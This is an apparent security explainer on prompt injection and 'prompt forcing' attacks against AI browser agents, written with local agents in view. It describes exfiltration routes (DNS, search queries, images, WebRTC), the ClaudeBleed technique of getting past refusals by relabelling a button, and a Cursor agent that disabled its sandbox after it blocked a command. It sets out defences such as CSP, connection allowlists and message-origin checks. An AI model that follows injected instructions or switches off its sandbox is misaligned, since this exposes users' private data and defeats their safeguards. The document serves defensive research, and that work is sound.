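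Brave, Google and Microsoft gave the researchers thoughtful responses. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. According to a later University of Washington news release, Perplexity also declined it, and Anthropic and Firefox's makers did not respond.

Most of these products use remote models, but the findings about access apply to local agents too. The table records what the browser gives the agent and which actions it allows, and neither depends on where the model runs. The refusals, however, came from particular large models and are weak evidence of how a small local model would behave. It was not always clear in the study whether an agent was unable to do something or had only declined. Firefox's limit was clearly built in, because the agent received only the text of the outer page when the user pressed a button.

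Wang and colleagues measured how often injections move data. An agent first handled private information on one page, then did an ordinary task on a second page that contained an attack. With BrowserOS running GPT-5.4, the agent leaked the exact data the attacker wanted in 3–42% of runs on imitation Reddit pages, depending on the type of data, and in 81–100% of runs on imitation Google Forms. The rate was probably higher on forms because an attacker controls everything on their own form, and a form that asks for personal information looks normal.

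### When an attacker takes over the page's process

So far, the attacker has only written text. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2026) studies an attacker who exploits a memory bug to take control of the process that displays a page. Browsers keep websites in separate processes, a practice called site isolation, so the attacker normally needs a second bug to reach the user's other sites.

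Lee and colleagues examined two open-source agentic browsers, BrowserOS and Vibe, and seven Chrome extensions. The extensions share a design in which a panel takes the user's instructions and sends them as messages to a background script, which runs the agent. The extension also places a small script in each web page to read text and press buttons, and that script shares a process with the page. The background scripts did not check whether a message came from the panel or from a web page. A hostile page that had taken over its own process could therefore send a message with a new task, and the agent would carry it out.

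The researchers tested this using known bugs in an old version of Chromium, the open-source browser that Chrome is built on. Eight of the nine products accepted forged tasks. The exception, WebPilot, could only summarise pages and had no risky actions. The researchers also extracted stored information from all nine, such as chat histories, email addresses or the keys that give access to a model provider.

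In BrowserOS, the forged task made the agent open a conference submission site where the victim was logged in, download the victim's unpublished paper and summarise its abstract. The agent then visited the attacker's site with the summary in the web address. Ordinary prompt injection made BrowserOS open a page of the attacker's choice in 89% of attempts, but it failed at tasks with several steps.

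The attack needs a serious browser bug. The researchers counted about one published Chrome vulnerability every two months that would let an attacker take over a page's process. An extension in up-to-date Chrome gets the fixes quickly, but Trail of Bits found many agentic browsers running Chromium versions that were weeks or months behind.

Developers can block the forged tasks with a few lines of code that accept instructions only from the panel. The browser labels each message with its sender's origin, and a hijacked page can't fake that label. BrowserOS fixed the reported flaws, but later moved its agent into a small server on the user's computer that takes instructions as web requests. Lee and colleagues found that a hostile page could send forged instructions to this server without exploiting a memory bug. A local agent with this design would have the same flaw.

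### Extending the same-origin policy to the conversation

Trail of Bits proposes that the agent keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. If the list is empty, the agent may send requests anywhere. If it contains one origin, the agent may contact only that origin. If it contains several, the agent may send no requests, because nobody can tell which source influenced the model's output.

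Suppose the user asks the extension agent to add the delivery date to their notes, and the shop's order page contains a malicious review.

1. The conversation contains no web content yet, so the list is empty.
2. The agent reads the order page, and the program adds the shop to the list. The agent may now contact only the shop.
3. The review tells the agent to read the user's email and send it to the attacker. If the agent reads the email tab, the list grows to two origins and the program blocks all further requests. If the agent tries to contact the attacker without reading the email, the program blocks that too.

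This stops the theft, but if the user's notes are on another website, it also stops the user's own task, because saving the date would send data to a second origin. A local-first assistant can avoid this by keeping the notes in its own storage, where saving a date sends no request. The saved note should keep the shop's label. Otherwise, an instruction in the review could be copied into the note, and the assistant would later read it as the user's own text.

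The rule prevents many other useful tasks, such as emailing someone a summary of an article or comparing laptops from three shops in an online spreadsheet. It restricts web search most, because Trail of Bits treats search results as coming from several origins. The agent could search only at the start of a conversation and could not open any of the results. The agent can still prepare text for the user to copy across by hand.

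A local agent can easily enforce this rule with ordinary code that keeps the list and checks it before each tool call. The check belongs in the background script, where a hostile page can't alter it. It covers the addresses that the agent contacts directly, but a page that the agent opens or clicks on can still send its own requests. Chrome also lets extensions request access to one site at a time. If the user has never granted access to their email, the browser blocks the agent's access even when the developer's check has a bug.

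Wang and colleagues built a more permissive version, SOPGuard, into BrowserOS. It tracks which origins contributed to each piece of text and asks the user before the agent writes that text on a different site. In their tests, it eliminated the violations and made tasks only 2–6% slower. But to avoid constant questions, SOPGuard has the model identify which sources it used, so part of the protection depends on the model that the attacker is trying to fool. The smallest model they tested was the least accurate at this, so the protection may be weaker for agents that run small models on laptops.

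### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google's approach limits the agent to the sites a task needs. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes Agent Origin Sets, which divide the permitted sites into read-only sites and read-writable sites, where the agent may also click and type. A gating function, which receives no web page content, decides whether each site the agent proposes is relevant to the user's request.

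In the full design, the delivery-date task would go roughly like this:

1. The agent proposes the shop and the notes site. The gating function makes the shop read-only and the notes site read-writable.
2. The agent reads the order page, and the malicious review persuades it to propose the user's email site. The gating function compares this with "Add the delivery date to my notes" and should refuse.
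3. The agent types the date into the notes site and saves it. It can't post anything on the shop's site, because that site is read-only.

The user gets the delivery date and the attacker gets nothing, which is clearly better than blocking every request. The review could still make the agent save the wrong date.

The weak point is deciding which sites are relevant. A request like "Sort out my deliveries" could justify access to several shops, a courier and the user's email, which gives an attacker many more sites to exploit. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Google determines relevance, or how well the decision withstands malicious input. Parker says that the first version tracked only the read-writable sites, which may explain why Gemini could still read frames from other sites in the University of Washington's tests a few weeks later.

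Agent Origin Sets can block tasks in which one page determines where to go next. A shop might use its returns page to tell customers to book a collection with a particular courier. The gating function has not received that page's content, so it may reject the courier's site as irrelevant. The full design also hides from the agent any frame loaded from a site outside the permitted sets. This removes advertisements, but it could also remove a booking calendar that another company supplies.

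A local extension agent can enforce the two sets by keeping text from other sites out of the model's input and refusing to act on those sites. Deciding which sites belong in each set is harder without Google's large models. A small local model could decide from the user's request and the site's name, but it would make more mistakes. Letting the user choose the tabs at the start of each task may be better, because it requires no model and is hard for a web page to influence.

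Chrome also restricts web addresses written by the model to known public ones, so that the model can't hide private data inside an address. A small developer would struggle to copy this check without Google's enormous index of public pages. The developer of a local agent would have to ask a server about each address, or let the agent open only the sites the user has picked.

### Leaks within a single website

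Rules based on origins do not protect one part of a website from another. In the Instagram attack, the agent could send the stolen messages through Instagram's own chat. Trail of Bits' proposed rule would allow this because only one origin is involved.

In *SPIDES*, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue that restoring the same-origin policy is not enough to protect users and gets in the way of legitimate work. They built 28 linked test websites and 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which required moving data between sites. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker dictates the model's output as soon as the model reads the attacker's text. Between 53% and 73% of attacks got past the SOPGuard defence, depending on the model.

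SPIDES relies on labels that websites add to parts of their pages. For example, a shop would mark its reviews as untrusted and the customer's saved card as readable only by the customer and the shop. SPIDES replaces the labelled text with placeholders. If the model requests the text of a review, the user must approve any later action that could affect an account. SPIDES stopped every attack and completed 67–86% of the ordinary tasks. It prompted the user for approval about 1.8 times per completed task, compared with 0.2 for SOPGuard.

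*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks the web requests from an agent's browser session against a policy for the current task. It works with existing agents, but it relies on websites providing descriptions of what their requests do. Zverev and colleagues object that *ceLLMate* doesn't track whether an attacker's text influenced a request that the policy allows.

The developer of a local agent could run either kind of check on the user's device, but can't make websites supply the information the checks need. If the agent supports only a few sites, the developer could write the labels and include them with the agent, but would have to update them whenever a site changed its layout.

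## How can stolen data leave when the developer runs no server?

An attacker who steals data through a local agent can send it to their own server. In Mint Security's experiment, the contents of the user's tabs went to the researchers' own machine, so it made no difference that the agent had no server. Anyone can rent a server and a domain name in a few minutes, and for some attacks a free social network account is enough. Nobody can recall the data afterwards, and Chromium's *Extensions Security FAQ* points out that uninstalling an extension does not delete what it has already sent to a remote server.

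An attacker who controls only text, such as a comment planted on a web page, can get data out only through the agent's tools and display. An attacker who gets malicious code into the agent, for example through an npm package, can send data out by any means the browser offers to scripts.

### Ways out of the browser

| Exit | How the data leaves | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request | A script or the *fetch* tool sends it to a web address | A server |
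| Form | The agent types it into a form and submits it | A server that receives the form |
| Navigation | The agent opens an address that contains it | A server |
| Image or link in an answer | The browser loads an image whose address contains it, or the user clicks such a link | A server |
| DNS lookup | The browser looks up a site name that contains it | Control of the domain, or a view of the user's network traffic |
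| Search | The agent includes it in a search query | A way to see the query |
| Message or post | The agent writes it on a site where the user is logged in | An account that can read the message |
| WebRTC | A script sends it over a connection designed for calls and file sharing | A machine with a known IP address |

Mint Security's attack used a direct request, and Brave's attack on Tabstack used a form. Trail of Bits mostly used navigation, telling agents to put the stolen data in a web address and open that address. In one of these attacks, the agent searched for nearby restaurants, worked out the user's city from the personalised results, and opened an address ending with the city's name. The user's location did not have to appear in any open tab.

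Images are easy to overlook because the agent needs no tool to load them. Many assistants display the model's output as formatted text, which may include images. If injected text causes the model to include an image from the attacker's site, the browser requests it as soon as the answer appears, and the image's address can contain part of the conversation. A link is safer because the user normally has to click it, but its visible text can hide where it leads. The note-taking assistant could avoid both problems by displaying answers as plain text with full web addresses.

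### How a list of permitted sites can leak

Trail of Bits used two methods to get data past defences that let an agent contact only a few reputable sites.

One leak used the Domain Name System (DNS), which browsers use to look up the numerical address for a site's name. The researchers had an agent open a subdomain of a permitted site, such as Wikipedia, with the stolen data as the first part of the name. The subdomain did not exist, but the browser still sent the name across the network to look it up. To read the data, the attacker must be able to watch the user's DNS traffic, and that traffic must be unencrypted, so this leak is more practical for someone who runs the user's Wi-Fi network, such as a café's, than for a remote attacker. If the attacker owns the domain, encryption doesn't help, because the lookup eventually reaches the attacker's name server.

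A developer can prevent the Wikipedia leak by permitting exact host names instead of every subdomain, and by checking the name before the browser looks it up.

The other leak went through Google Search. The researchers combined the stolen data with rarely searched words in a query. An attacker can monitor such queries in Google Search Console, which shows website owners which searches their pages appeared in. The agent contacted only Google, which many allowlists would permit, so listing exact host names doesn't prevent this leak. The developer has to remove the search tool or follow Trail of Bits' rule of allowing searches only at the start of a conversation.

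Stolen data can also leave through any permitted site where people can publish things. On a W3C mailing list in 2018, Google's Artur Janc gave the example of an attacker who saves stolen data in the victim's public profile and then reads it there. Even if the note-taking assistant can contact only the notes site, the agent can still publish a bank balance if that site has a "share" button. A permitted site is therefore safe only if the attacker can't read anything the agent sends there.

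### What Content Security Policy blocks

Content Security Policy (CSP) is a header that a website sends with a page to tell the browser what the page may load and where it may connect. The note-taking page assistant could use this policy, where `'self'` means the notes site and `models.example` is the host of the weights:

```
Content-Security-Policy: default-src 'none';
  script-src 'self' 'wasm-unsafe-eval'; worker-src 'self';
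  style-src 'self'; connect-src 'self' https://models.example;
  img-src 'self'; form-action 'self'
```

| Directive | What it controls | Effect on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| `default-src` | Kinds of loading that the policy does not list separately | Blocks frames, fonts and media |
| `script-src` | Scripts and WebAssembly | Runs the site's own scripts and the WebAssembly that the model needs |
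| `worker-src` | Background workers | Lets the model run in the site's own worker |
| `style-src` | Style sheets | Loads only the site's own |
| `connect-src` | Requests from scripts, including WebSockets | Limits *fetch* to the notes site and the host of the weights |
| `img-src` | Images | Stops an image in an answer from carrying data to another site |
| `form-action` | Where forms may send data | Stops the page from submitting a form to another site |

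If a hidden instruction makes the model call *fetch* with an attacker's address that contains the user's notes, the browser blocks the request, even if the developer forgot to make the tool check the address.

W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026) warns that a policy without `default-src` can't prevent exfiltration, because some requests, such as prefetches, have no directive of their own. Data can also leave through the policy's most permissive directive. For example, a developer who wants notes to display pictures from anywhere might write `img-src *`, which would let the page send data to any server in an image's URL. The policy also needs a `form-action` directive, because `default-src` doesn't cover form submissions. The site should also send the policy with the worker's script, since a worker loaded from its own file follows the policy sent with that file.

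### Exits that Content Security Policy leaves open

CSP can't generally stop a page from opening another site's address. The `navigate-to` directive was designed to prevent this, but the working group never settled how to handle redirects and removed it from the specification in September 2022, according to CentralCSP's *navigate-to*. Mozilla's *Remove (disabled by default) CSP directive `navigate-to`* also cites concerns that the directive could leak information about other sites. No browser shipped it. So if the page assistant's model puts the notes into a link and uses *click*, the policy above won't stop the notes from leaving.

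WebRTC is the other large gap. Browsers use it for video calls, but scripts can also use it to send any data directly to another machine, and `connect-src` does not cover it. Sansec's *Novel WebRTC skimmer bypasses security controls at $100+ billion car maker* (2026) describes malicious code that the e-commerce security company found in a car maker's online shop in March. The code stole payment details and sent them over WebRTC, which a strict CSP would not have blocked. Sansec had not seen payment thieves use WebRTC before. WebRTC traffic is encrypted and doesn't use HTTP, so network tools that inspect web requests miss it too.

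The current CSP draft has a `webrtc` directive that can block these connections. Sansec reports experimental support in Chrome, but CentralCSP's *webrtc* says that no browser had shipped the directive by mid-2026 and that Chrome logs a warning that the directive is unrecognised. Adding `webrtc 'block'` does no harm, but developers shouldn't rely on it.

None of the note-taking assistant's four tools opens a WebRTC connection, so a prompt injection can't use them to send data that way. A malicious package could open one, and so could the model if the developer added a tool that runs JavaScript.

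Mozilla's *Implement CSP 'webrtc' directive*, an entry in Firefox's bug tracker, includes a comment that CSP was never meant to prevent exfiltration and shouldn't be expected to do so reliably. In the same discussion, a developer of Peergos, a private storage system, explains that the project aims to run untrusted web apps on users' private data without letting the apps send it anywhere, which is very close to what a local agent needs.

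### Chrome's connection allowlists

Chrome now has a more suitable mechanism. Google's *Chrome 152* (2026) lists Connection Allowlists among the features of the stable release of August 25. A site sends a list of permitted destinations, and Chrome checks every connection from the page against it:

```
Connection-Allowlist: (response-origin "https://models.example/notes/*")
```

`response-origin` means the site that served the page. The list applies to all kinds of connection, so the developer doesn't have to work out whether data might leave through a font or an image. Google's *Connection Allowlists origin trial* (2026) includes navigations, redirects, WebRTC and DNS prefetches (lookups that a page requests in advance). One reason Google gives for the feature is that a site may want to run AI-generated code without letting it send users' data elsewhere.

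The note-taking assistant could use this list together with the CSP above. If the model then put the notes in a link to the attacker's site and clicked it, Chrome should block the navigation. Chrome would presumably also block legitimate links from the page to other sites, so users would have to copy the address into a new tab.

With an allowlist in place, Chrome refuses redirects by default because a permitted server could use one to send the browser to a different address. Some file hosts redirect large downloads to another server, so this default would stop the model from loading. The developer could set `redirects=allow`, but Report URI's *Connection Allowlist* warns that any permitted site could then lead to one that is not on the list. Serving the weights directly from the notes site is safer. Developers can first try a list in report-only mode to find out what it would break.

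Other browsers ignore the header, according to Report URI, which collects reports of blocked connections for websites. Chromium's *Intent to Experiment* (2026) recorded no position from Firefox or Safari in March. Users of those browsers still depend on CSP, despite its gaps.

Even in Chrome, the list applies to one page or worker, not the whole site. In the draft specification *Connection Allowlists*, West warns that a malicious script could find another page on the same site with a looser list and send the data from there. If the notes site has a help page with no list, for example, a script in the assistant might open that page, take control of it and use its unrestricted connection. The developer should therefore send the header with every page on the site. West also suggests sandboxing the restricted page so that it no longer shares the site's origin, but the assistant would then lose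 direct access to the notes in the site's storage.

Data can also leave through frames, because the list covers only a page's own connections and a frame may have looser rules. Another Chromium notice titled *Intent to Prototype* proposes letting a page impose its list on the frames inside it. Until that ships, an assistant with private data should not contain other companies' frames. These measures don't stop an attacker who controls the web host, because they can remove both headers.

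### Why a page's policy does not bind an extension

If the note-taking assistant is an extension, the headers on the notes page have almost no effect on what the assistant does elsewhere, because they apply to that page. The agent runs in the extension's background script and acts in other tabs.

The bank's headers don't restrict the extension either. W3C's specification advises browsers not to let a page's CSP interfere with extensions, because the user's wishes should take priority over the website's. Chromium also lets an extension remove the CSP header from any site it has permission to access. So an extension agent can read a balance from a bank page and send it out from the background script, even if the page's CSP is very strict.

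An extension can have its own CSP, and a tight `connect-src` would limit which addresses the assistant's *fetch* tool can reach. The agent could still open a tab at the attacker's address or use *fill* and *click* to post a message on a social network. Narrow host permissions don't prevent it from opening the tab either, because an extension can open a site it has no permission to read.

The developer's own check on destinations therefore has to cover every tool, including those that open tabs or submit forms. An attacker who only injects text has to work through the tools and so can't skip the check, but one who runs code inside the extension can.

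### Three configurations of the note-taking assistant

The table assumes that the assistant keeps its notes on the device.

| Configuration | Exits that remain | Functions lost |
|---|---|---|
| Offline after loading | None over the network until the device reconnects | Web pages that are not already open, search, sync, remote fallback and updates |
| A short list of permitted hosts | The permitted hosts, if an attacker can read what they receive. Outside Chrome, also navigation and WebRTC | Search, other websites and images from them |
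| Open web access | All of them | None |

If the browser goes offline after the assistant has loaded, the delivery-date task still works as long as the user has already opened the order page or pasted it into the notes. The assistant can also summarise, translate and search old notes. A malicious review can still cause the assistant to alter or delete notes, since that needs no connection.

Turning off the device's network is the most reliable way to keep data from leaving. The page itself can block some routes by adding a stricter CSP once the model has loaded, because additional policies can only tighten the existing one. This wouldn't block navigation, though, and a worker that is already running would keep its own policy. A service worker that answers every request from stored files doesn't work as a barrier, according to a discussion on Firefox's bug tracker, because it can't control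 navigation to other sites and a forced reload bypasses it.

**A short list of permitted hosts** is probably the best default for the page assistant. The list can contain only the notes site and the host of the weights and still allow updates. If the notes site only serves files and has no accounts or public posts, an attacker would need access to its server logs to read anything the agent sent there.

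For an extension agent, the list must also include every site where the user wants the agent to work. Adding the shop is fairly safe if the agent can only read it, but adding email or Instagram gives an attacker somewhere to send the data. The developer can reduce this risk by permitting *read tab* on those sites while blocking *fill* and *click*.

Some tasks need open web access, such as comparing laptops from shops the user has never visited. A list of allowed destinations can't protect an agent doing such a task, so the developer has to limit the data it can access. One way is to do the research in a separate session without the user's cookies, as Trail of Bits recommends, and also without the user's notes. An attacker who took over that session could learn what the user was shopping for, but not what was in their notes.

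### Data that waits for a connection

Going offline can delay a leak without preventing it. Suppose the user disconnects, pastes in an order page with a malicious review and asks the assistant to save the delivery date. The review contains an instruction to send the user's notes to the attacker. The model follows it, but *fetch* fails because there is no connection. If the program retries failed requests automatically, it sends the notes when the user reconnects.

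Other features can have the same effect. A saved answer may contain an image that failed to load offline, and the browser will request it when the user reopens the conversation online. An injected instruction may end up in a note that the assistant reads the following week. An extension agent might press "send" in a webmail page that stores outgoing messages until the connection returns.

A more direct method is for malicious code to save a copy of the conversation in the site's storage and ask Chrome to wake a service worker when the device is next online, even if the user has closed the page. West notes that a service worker's connection list is separate from those of the pages it serves, so the developer has to send one with the worker's script too.

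The simplest precaution is to cancel failed tool requests instead of queuing them. If the assistant must queue something, such as a note to sync, it should check the destination again just before sending and show the user what data it will send. The connection limits should also apply all the time, because an assistant whose only protection is being offline loses it as soon as the user reconnects.

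Users who disconnect before handling something sensitive can delete the conversation and any notes it produced before reconnecting. This removes most of the data waiting to be sent, but not messages in another site's outbox. If the assistant is an extension, uninstalling it may not be enough either. Chromium warns that scripts the extension has already placed in open pages can keep running until the user leaves those pages, and that any service workers it has installed on websites will remain.

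## Can extensions, web pages or local programs give the agent orders?

Extensions, web pages and local programs can give the agent orders if it accepts commands without checking who sent them. An attacker can then send a task through the same channel as the user's requests, and the model will treat it as the user's. The attacker doesn't need to hide instructions in a shop review and hope the model obeys them.

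Gal Weizman of Forever Security calls this prompt forcing, according to Xakep's *Вредоносное расширение может перехватить контроль над ИИ-помощниками в Chromium-браузерах* (2026). Training a model to resist prompt injection does little to prevent prompt forcing. Ankura (2026), a consultancy, points out that a forced prompt never reaches the model's guardrails as untrusted content. The program around the model therefore has to provide the defence, by establishing who sent each command before passing it on.

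The note-taking assistant should take tasks only from its own panel. If it is an extension agent, a task might also arrive in a message from a web page or another extension, through an altered version of its interface, or through a network port on the user's machine.

### Messages from web pages

An extension can let chosen websites send it messages. Anthropic's Claude for Chrome used this for an introductory tutorial, in which claude.ai could send the extension a message called `onboarding_task` containing a prompt for Claude to carry out. Koi's *ShadowPrompt* describes how the security company found that any website could send one:

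1. **A broad list.** The extension accepted messages from every subdomain of claude.ai. One of them hosted code from Arkose Labs, which supplies Anthropic's CAPTCHA, a test that tells people from bots.
2. **An old file.** Arkose had left an outdated version of its code online. This version accepted text from any page and displayed it as HTML, so the text could include a script.
3. **A hidden frame.** The attacker's page loaded the old version in an invisible frame and sent it a script.
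4. **A forged task.** The script ran on a claude.ai subdomain and sent the extension a prompt.

The victim only had to visit the attacker's page. Claude could then read the victim's email or send messages from their account. Koi reported the flaw on December 26, 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On January 15, Anthropic released a version that accepts messages only from exactly `https://claude.ai`.

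The attack would work just as well on an extension with a local model. But the developer of a local agent has less need to accept messages from websites, because users don't have to log in to an account on one. Chrome blocks these messages unless the extension's manifest, its settings file, names the sites that may send them, so leaving out the list blocks them all. A developer who does need them should list exact origins and accept a few fixed commands, such as "open the settings", instead of free text.

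Web pages can also reach an agent through the scripts that the agent places in them. Lee and colleagues showed that a page can use these scripts to send the agent forged tasks once it has taken over its own process. The extensions that accepted such tasks included Sider, which has 6 million users.

Checking the extension's ID doesn't prevent this, because the panel and the scripts in web pages share the same ID. The background script has to check the origin instead:

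```
chrome.runtime.onMessage.addListener((message, sender) => {
  if (sender.origin !== self.location.origin) return;
  startTask(message.task);
});
```

The second line ignores any message that did not come from one of the extension's own pages, such as the panel. The assistant still needs text from web pages, so it should receive that text in a separate kind of message that can never start a task.

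### ClaudeBleed and messages from other extensions

Other extensions can bypass an exact origin check by running their own code inside an approved website. LayerX, a browser security company, used this method against Claude for Chrome in an attack known as ClaudeBleed. It reported the flaw on April 27, 2026, about three months after Anthropic tightened the origin check.

LayerX built a small extension that placed a script in claude.ai. Chrome normally isolates such scripts from the page's own, but an extension can choose to run them as part of the page. The script sent the same `onboarding_task` message Koi had used, and Claude's extension accepted it because it came from claude.ai.

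LayerX stresses that its extension declared no permissions, but the extension was slightly less stealthy than that suggests. Chrome normally warns users at installation that an extension with such a script can read and change data on that site. Someone installing an extension that claims to tidy up Claude's chat window would expect that warning, but would not expect the extension to gain access to their email.

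LayerX's extension used Claude to share a Google Drive file called "Top Secret" with an outsider and to copy code from a private GitHub repository. It also had Claude summarise the user's last five emails, send the summary to an outside address and delete the sent message.

Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, so the extension kept sending "Yes, proceed" until Claude went ahead. Claude consistently refused some actions, such as sharing an organisation's files with outsiders. The researchers got around these refusals by changing the text on the page. For example, they renamed the "Share" button "Request feedback" and then asked Claude to click it.

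Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and would remove the message handler in a coming release. Version 1.0.70, released on May 6, kept the handler but asked for approval in Claude's side panel, where another extension can't press the buttons. But Claude also has an "Act without asking" mode, and LayerX found a way to open a session that behaved like this mode even when the user had chosen to be asked. The bypass took the researchers less than three hours, according to aicentral, in *Open Sesame!*.

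LayerX recommends that the extension require signed requests from the page, accept messages only from named extensions, and tie each approval to one specific action. Signing is probably the weakest of these measures, because if the page holds the signing secret, a script running as part of the page may be able to use it too. A local agent can avoid this problem by taking no commands from websites.

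Extensions can also message each other directly. If the agent's manifest doesn't mention outside messages, Chrome lets every other extension send them but blocks websites from doing so. Messages from extensions have no effect unless the agent has code that listens for them, but a developer might add such code so that a companion extension can start tasks. The browser attaches the sender's ID to each message, and the agent should check it against a short list of permitted IDs. An agent with no companion extensions should set that list to empty.

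### CVE-2026-0628 and changes to the agent's interface

If a vendor loads its agent's controls from a website, another extension may be able to alter them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described such a flaw in Chrome (CVE-2026-0628) in March 2026.

Chrome's Gemini panel displays the web app from gemini.google.com. The app has only a website's powers in an ordinary tab, but in the panel Chrome also gave it access to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone. Extensions can change web traffic through declarativeNetRequest, a feature ad blockers rely on. Chrome mistakenly let them change the app's traffic inside the panel too, so an extension could insert its own code and use the panel's powers.

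The user only had to open the panel. The researchers' extension could then start the camera and microphone without asking, read files and folders, and take screenshots of any HTTPS site. It could also display a fake login page inside what looked like part of Chrome. Unit 42 reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and Google fixed it in early January in Chrome 143.0.7499.192.

In September 2026, Weizman showed that similar attacks worked on four other products and named the family BragJack. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains that all five assistants have a "brain" on the company's servers and a "body" in the browser that takes orders from a trusted web page. The malicious extension takes over that page and uses it to send its own orders to the body.

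| Product | How the extension got in | What it could do | Official fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini | Altered the Gemini app inside the panel | Read files, take screenshots, use the camera and microphone | January 2026 |
| Perplexity Comet | Took over a test site that the agent trusted | Control the agent, read files and browsing history, take screenshots | Patched, with no CVE |
| Edge with Copilot | Inserted a prompt while the agent was switching modes | Control the agent | July 2, 2026 (CVE-2026-55945) |
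| Opera Neon | Used a variant of the same method | Control the agent | Patched, with no CVE |
| Claude for Chrome | Used a marketing page that could send prompts to the side panel | Control the agent | Patched, with no CVE |

Comet was the worst case. Its agent trusted several Perplexity addresses, including `testing.perplexity.com`, which had weaker protection than the main site. The extension cancelled that address's usual redirect to the main site and put a script in the test page. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome, Edge* reports that the hijacked agent then read the test account's last five emails and sent a summary of them to another address.

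Edge's agent had separate "Think" and "Do" modes. Weizman found a race condition, a flaw that depends on precise timing, which let the extension insert a prompt as the agent switched modes and then restore the agent's ability to act. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 4.2 out of 10, compared with 8.8 for the one in Chrome.

Ankura reports that the vendors have patched the flaws. The Hacker News notes that the findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude rest on Forever Security's own account, although the vendors paid bounties for them. Nobody has reported a real attack of this kind. Such an attack also requires the victim to have installed an extension that is malicious or that a new owner has made malicious. That is a significant requirement, but a realistic one given what happened to ShotBird and QuickLens.

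An extension with permission for every site can read the user's email without an agent. By hijacking an agent, it can also gain powers that extensions lack, such as access to local files. It doesn't need separate code for each webmail site, because the agent can navigate each site itself. Xakep adds that security software may have trouble detecting the theft, since the browser's own assistant carries it out.

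A local model wouldn't prevent these attacks, because the forced prompt would go to that model instead. But an extension agent that needs no server can include its whole interface in its own package. Chrome doesn't let one extension insert scripts into another's pages or alter the files they load from the package, so the agent can close this path by accepting commands only from those packaged pages. If the developer hosts the control panel on a website to make updates easier, the agent has the same weakness as Comet.

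The page assistant can't protect itself this way, since any extension with access to the notes site can change the page and press its buttons. This adds little to the extension's power, because the assistant can act only on the notes site, where such an extension can already read and change everything.

### Approval that a script cannot give

User approval can stop a forged command that gets past the other checks, but only if the approval comes from the user. ClaudeBleed worked at first because the approval, "Yes, proceed", was an ordinary message that could also be forged. The agent should draw its approval box in its own panel and accept answers only there. Each approval should cover one action, with its exact recipient and content, and expire after use. Otherwise a script could get approval for a harmless action and reuse it for a harmful one.

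The agent must also get a website's identity from the browser, not from the website. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes Forever Security's tests of browsers inside AI coding tools. In GitHub Copilot, a page could set the address that the app displayed, and the app checked only that the text looked like a web address. The researchers used this to present their page as GitHub's login page. A user who sees that false address beside an approval request is unlikely to make the right choice.

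People also approve things they haven't examined. In Cursor, another of the tools, a page showed a button labelled "Start setup" with a command for the agent hidden behind it. The agent asked to run the command, and the user could approve it by pressing Enter. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although the page hadn't told it to. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on October 1, 2026.

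Anthropic and Microsoft declined other reports from the same research because their tools ask developers whether they trust a project folder before opening it. Weizman reasonably objected that everyone grants that trust because the tools are unusable without it. A user's answer to one early question about a whole folder is weak evidence that they want a particular file to read the rest of the disk. Users can judge the risk better when the tool asks about a specific action.

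### Model servers on the user's machine

Many agents that people call local run the model outside the browser, in a separate program such as Ollama, which can handle larger models than fit comfortably in a browser tab. The program is a small server on the same machine, and the agent sends it prompts as web requests. Other local servers provide tools, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to files, databases and other programs.

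A port is a number that identifies one server on a machine. Ollama normally uses port 11434 at the address 127.0.0.1, also called localhost, which always means "this machine". A server that listens only there refuses connections from other machines, but the browser runs on the same machine and runs code from every website the user opens. A script on a hostile page can ask the browser to contact 127.0.0.1, and the connection then comes from a program that the user started. Developers often treat refusing outside connections as sufficient protection because they assume that whatever connects from the same machine is working for the user.

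Binding to 127.0.0.1 therefore limits which machines can connect but doesn't authenticate the sender. The server still can't determine whether a request comes from the note-taking assistant or from an advertisement in another tab.

Some users set Ollama to listen on every network connection so that they can use it from a phone or a second computer, which removes the limit on which machines can contact it. In January 2026, security researchers at SentinelLABS and Censys reported about 175,000 Ollama servers in 130 countries that anyone on the internet could reach. An attacker can contact those servers directly, without luring the user to a web page.

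The harm depends on what the server does. Someone who reaches a plain model server can use the computer's processing power and perhaps delete models, but the server normally holds no notes or emails to read. Someone who reaches a tool server, or an agent gateway that accepts tasks and runs the agent, can get access to everything the agent can access.

### What cross-origin rules block

The same-origin policy also applies to local servers, so a hostile page can send a request to a local server but can't read the reply unless the server's headers allow it.

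Before sending a less ordinary request, such as one that declares its content as JSON, the browser sends a preflight request to check whether the server accepts such requests from the site. If the server doesn't allow them, the browser never sends the actual request.

Simple requests, such as those that load an image or submit a basic form, need no preflight. If a tool server runs a command whenever it gets a request for a particular web address, a page can trigger the command with a simple request. The command runs even though the attacker can't read the reply. Some servers also accept JSON labelled as plain text, which lets a page send it without a preflight.

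WebSockets have even less protection. The browser sends the server the origin of the page requesting the connection, but the server must decide whether to refuse it. If the server doesn't check the origin, the page can both send commands and read the replies.

Users and developers sometimes turn these protections off. Ollama normally accepts browser requests only from a short list of local origins, so it rejects a browser extension until the user changes the `OLLAMA_ORIGINS` setting. Setting it to `*` is the quickest way to make the extension work, but it also lets every website use the model and read its answers. Entering the extension's exact origin is safer.

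### How DNS rebinding gets around them

DNS rebinding makes a local server appear to be part of the attacker's website. The attack could work against an Ollama server on port 11434 that doesn't check which site name a request is for.

1. The user opens a page that contains a hidden frame from `http://hostile.example:11434`. The attacker's DNS server gives the address of the attacker's machine and tells the browser to remember it only briefly.
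2. The frame loads a script from that machine. The script's origin is `http://hostile.example:11434`.
3. The attacker changes the DNS answer to 127.0.0.1.
4. The script requests another file from its own site. The browser looks up the name again and connects to Ollama.

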